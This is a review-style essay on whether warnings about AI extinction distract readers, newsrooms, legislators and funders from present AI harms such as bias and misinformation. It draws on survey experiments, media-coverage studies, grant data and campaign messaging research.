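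The claim that talk of extinction crowds out other AI harms can mean that readers who hear about extinction worry less about fraud or bias, that newsrooms give those harms less space, or that legislators and funders give them less time and money. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a parliamentary committee might devote its hearings to superintelligence while readers remain as worried about biased software as before.

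According to a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, talk of extinction might distract from other AI harms because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Even with limited attention, though, people who start reading about extinction may read less about cryptocurrency rather than less about biased software. A warning about one danger of a technology may also make them more alert to its other dangers.

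### What happens to readers' concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

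Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers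 usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
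| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences for immediate risks are positive, though only one of these is significant after the correction. If talk of extinction distracted readers from immediate risks, the differences should be negative. The headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction without clearly making them less worried about anything else.

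The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses statistical significance. Their ratings may have been lower because losing a job looks less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same readers rated immediate risks as slightly more likely, which does not fit the idea that they had stopped caring about them.

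The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, but it was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and people rated every statement, whereas in the second they rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the title of their article. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes similarly says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

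Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than biased software by almost any standard, so some participants may not have pictured it literally, or the ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference.

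Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because the claim is about which harms people prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking questions in the first two experiments, but the main results in their article are based on ratings.

Reading five headlines in a survey also differs from following the news for years. Agenda-setting is supposed to work through repetition: editors return to a subject until readers think it important. By February 2024 the participants, including those shown no headlines, had already lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had distracted them from other AI harms, five more headlines would have made little difference, and the experiment would have missed the effect.

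The experiment also leaves out displacement. Someone who spends a train journey reading about superintelligence may stay as worried about facial recognition as she was before, but she has not used that time to learn about it. To measure this loss, researchers would have to compare what people know after months of reading different news.

Outside the laboratory, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher in the months after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. Interest in AI as a whole was also growing, so these searches might have grown faster without the warnings. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, after a much longer period of coverage, more Americans said they feared people misusing AI than said they feared autonomous agents. Years of talk about runaway machines have therefore not stopped the public from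 worrying about misuse, though they may have reduced that worry.

### What newsrooms cover

Existential risk takes up little of the news about AI's harms. Allaham and colleagues looked at 16,312 articles from 27 countries, all reporting a harm, and counted how many mentioned each kind of risk. An article could count towards several kinds.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles that report a harm | Largest components |
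|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Economic harm 25.3%, deception and manipulation 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy 13.6%, discrimination 13.0% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | – |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% | – |
| Existential | 7.2% | – |
| Environmental | 1.9% | – |

Discrimination alone appeared in almost twice as many articles as existential risk. Articles on existential risk made up less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers downloaded. Among articles that reported a harm, the share on existential risk varied little between regions. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa. A language model sorted the articles, and in a check of 1,060 summaries it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category, so small differences between categories mean little.

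These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news between January 2022 and October 2024. But because they combine nearly three years of coverage, they can't rule out that it displaced other harms for shorter periods. Extinction could have displaced stories about bias for six weeks in the spring of 2023 without much effect on the total. The figures also exclude paywalled articles and do not reflect how prominent each article was. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that danger from particular uses of AI and broad or unspecified threats both took up a larger share of the sentences they read after the launch.

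In the 27-country data, outlets at both political extremes reported more of nearly every kind of risk than the outlets rated least biased. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risk most often, in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent at left-leaning ones. This pattern suggests that newsrooms did not have to choose between extinction and present harms, since outlets that wrote most about one would then have written less about the other.

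*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms described in articles from six countries into seven categories. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. The two groups often described different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman arrested after a false face match.

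This second study has no separate category for extinction. It places extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers ordinary malfunctions. Articles in this category tended to warn about the end of humanity in right-leaning outlets and to raise complaints such as easily broken chatbot safeguards in left-leaning ones. The whole category appeared in 20 per cent of American articles that reported a harm, which gives a rough upper limit for extinction. Only about 460 articles came from right-leaning outlets. The study also uses the same news database and period as the 27-country one, so it is not independent confirmation.

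National differences were larger for everyday harms. Inequality, economic damage and environmental damage appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's post-apartheid history and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why outlets in both countries wrote so much about discrimination and toxic content. On this view, a country's existing concerns shape its AI coverage at least as much as warnings from Silicon Valley do.

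Piper and Pearman give another reason to doubt that talk of extinction makes coverage more cautious. Most of the extra caution they found in North American stories about AI was associated with a negative tone that the same outlets also used for other subjects, so it may come from the habits of North American journalism.

The lessons Piper and Pearman drew from the articles also seem to concern present harms more than extinction. The words that set North American stories apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Coverage was most negative on politics, and also negative on the media, entertainment and law, where people were already arguing about faked images and copyright. Stories about healthcare and finance were more positive. Piper and Pearman did not count extinction separately, so these patterns only hint at what the caution was about.

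The small share for environmental risks is a reason not to read too much into any of these figures. Fewer than one in 50 articles that reported a harm mentioned the environment, yet two years later electricity and water use by data centres was the main AI issue in the midterm elections. Warnings of extinction returned to the front pages that same year, and although they may have slowed the issue's rise, they did not prevent it.

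### What legislators and funders do

Some critics accept that readers can worry about two things at once but doubt that governments can act on both. A British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also argues that the focus on existential risk reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, and that most discussion of immediate harms neglects poorer countries such as Kenya, where political misinformation was a problem before chatbots existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented harms. The review considers the question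 unresolved, accepting Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but not about institutions, funding or regulation.

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is probably the critics' best example. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers and one with harms to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. This division of work is reasonable, since a runaway model would threaten every country and a biased welfare system usually harms people in one. But it only works if those bodies and governments do address bias and misinformation.

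In the United States, policymakers at first addressed other AI harms alongside the dangers of advanced models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, a few days before the UK's AI Safety Summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month about diverted attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy during 2023, though bills are easy to introduce and few of these became law.

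Later setbacks for work on present harms do not fit the distraction theory well. Trump cancelled Biden's order after returning to office, and Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in February 2025. By then both governments were talking less about catastrophe than they had in 2023, so work on bias gave way to faster development and national security rather than to concern about extinction.

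American states have meanwhile passed many laws on harms unrelated to extinction. Forty-five have dealt specifically with sexually explicit deepfakes, according to a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. Politicians agree more easily when there is an obvious victim, as in the Grok scandal. Bias in hiring software is harder to prove, and employers support the software, so progress on deepfakes does not show that legislators have time for every present harm.

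A political bargain could do more damage than distraction. The June 2026 draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte combined federal rules for frontier AI with a three-year ban on state AI laws. It could have added protection against catastrophic risks while removing some state protections against everyday ones, depending on what counted as an AI law. Sponsors left such a ban out of the December proposals, but negotiators could bring it back.

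Funding is easier to measure than attention. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of groups that work on present harms, and several of these groups received larger grants in the year of the extinction warnings than two years earlier.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021, per year | Grant in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
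| Ford, to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

These grants suggest that the warnings did not cause a sudden loss of funds, but they are weak evidence of anything more. Foundations take months to approve a grant and may have decided on some of these before the warnings, and the table leaves out any group that received money in 2021 but none in 2023. Later commitments also suggest no loss of funds. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and the $500 million Humanity AI programme followed in 2025. The warnings may even have helped, since a foundation that thought extinction was getting too much attention had a reason to fund work on present harms. But funding for that work might also have grown faster without the warnings.

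### Is extinction too remote to mobilise people?

Some people who believe AI poses an existential risk have the opposite worry, that talking about extinction achieves too little. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They want to make voters care about AI through its everyday harms, then use the resulting pressure to get laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

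The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has lived through a takeover by machines. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and the paper does not test whether they apply to warnings about AI.

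Fear of nuclear war is a counterexample, because it produced large movements and the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote to people then, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings of extinction should become more effective once people have seen AI cause a serious disaster. The Hugging Face break-in may have had a little of this effect in 2026, though it hurt nobody.

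The paper's own evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they showed each person four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction fell in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

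With only three messages per theme, one sentence can change a theme's ranking. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the score for mental health. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about neutral. The abstract says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

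A larger problem is that people may prefer one message to another without acting on either. Some message has to come last in a contest, and its rank cannot show whether it would move many people or none. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected them to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political pressure than one would expect from its score.

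A newer British trial came closer to measuring action by testing how willing people were to act after reading about harms from AI. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran it with 3,467 adults in March 2026, according to the online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

| | American survey, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
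| What the researchers measured | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Willingness to act after reading about a harm |
| Best result | Jobs | Environmental harm (100 on an index) |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14, the lowest score |

Extinction came last in two countries under two different methods, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. The top result differed. Environmental messages came first in Britain, but the American survey did not include any, and jobs did much less well in Britain than in America. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores harms relative to each other. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act.

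The British trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. The petition is the most useful measurement in either study, but the essay gives only the total, not the figure for each group. If people who had read about extinction signed nearly as often as the others, the low index score would matter much less.

The essay is a second-hand account, and some of its other claims are wrong or doubtful. Its author, a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, writes that Seismic's polling found concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say that this concern held steady at around 60 per cent. The essay's author also credits them with the argument that a story needs a hero and a victim, which is not one of their three reasons. The essay's figures for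 the trial may be accurate, but they need checking against the lab's own report.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. That may explain why a noisy data centre or a biased hiring program scores higher than extinction, since people can blame somebody for either one. But people who warn of extinction can also blame somebody. The 2023 statement named no culprit, while Jacob Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives and drew a much larger public reaction than most researchers had. A low score for extinction in general may therefore hide large differences between ways of talking about it.

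Other experiments suggest that people do respond to warnings of catastrophe, at least when they are already reading or listening to one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The audience was not typical, since 93 per cent agreed at least somewhat before the event, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment with stories and recommends vivid accounts that put a human face on the danger. If that works, extinction is hard to communicate partly because it is abstract, and a good writer can make it less so.

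Asking people whether they have changed their minds tends to exaggerate such effects, because someone who has just read a warning knows which answer the researcher is hoping for. In a small pilot by Wilson, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. Hoes and Gilardi instead compared separate groups and found that existential headlines moved people by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

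The person who delivers a message may matter less than campaigners think. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, tested messages about AI's energy use in an online experiment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment does not show whether the same would be true of the head of an AI company, whom most people distrust, or a bereaved parent.

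Outside surveys, concrete harms seem to mobilise people somewhat more than extinction does. The essay on the British trial contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march, and the Future of Life Institute's own statement against superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering against data centres in Virginia that drew nearly 200 activists from both parties, fewer than PauseAI had in London. The data-centre movement's strength is its spread, with more than 800 local groups in 49 states by the essay's count. It also wins, because a county can refuse a building permit but cannot stop a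 company from training a model.

Warnings about extinction may also persuade politicians more readily than the public. ControlAI, with a team of three, used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures. A campaigner who needs a few votes in a committee can explain an unfamiliar danger in an hour's meeting, which is impossible with millions of voters.

Critics of extinction talk give campaigners much the same advice as Trippenbach and colleagues do. The AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* calls for AI to resonate as something that affects "people's material lives". The institute studies the power of technology companies and wants to reduce it. The two groups could campaign together against a data centre or for safer chatbots, but they would want different laws afterwards.

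The least tested part of the plan is the idea that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules on catastrophic ones. In an analysis for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab observed that protests over particular harms, such as police use of facial recognition, had stayed local and separate. The essay expresses the hope that rules on child safety will create testing and oversight that regulators can later apply to the most powerful models, but acknowledges that this is its least proven claim. A government could give most of these campaigners what they asked for by banning companion chatbots for children and blocking a few data centres, without restricting the training of more powerful models.
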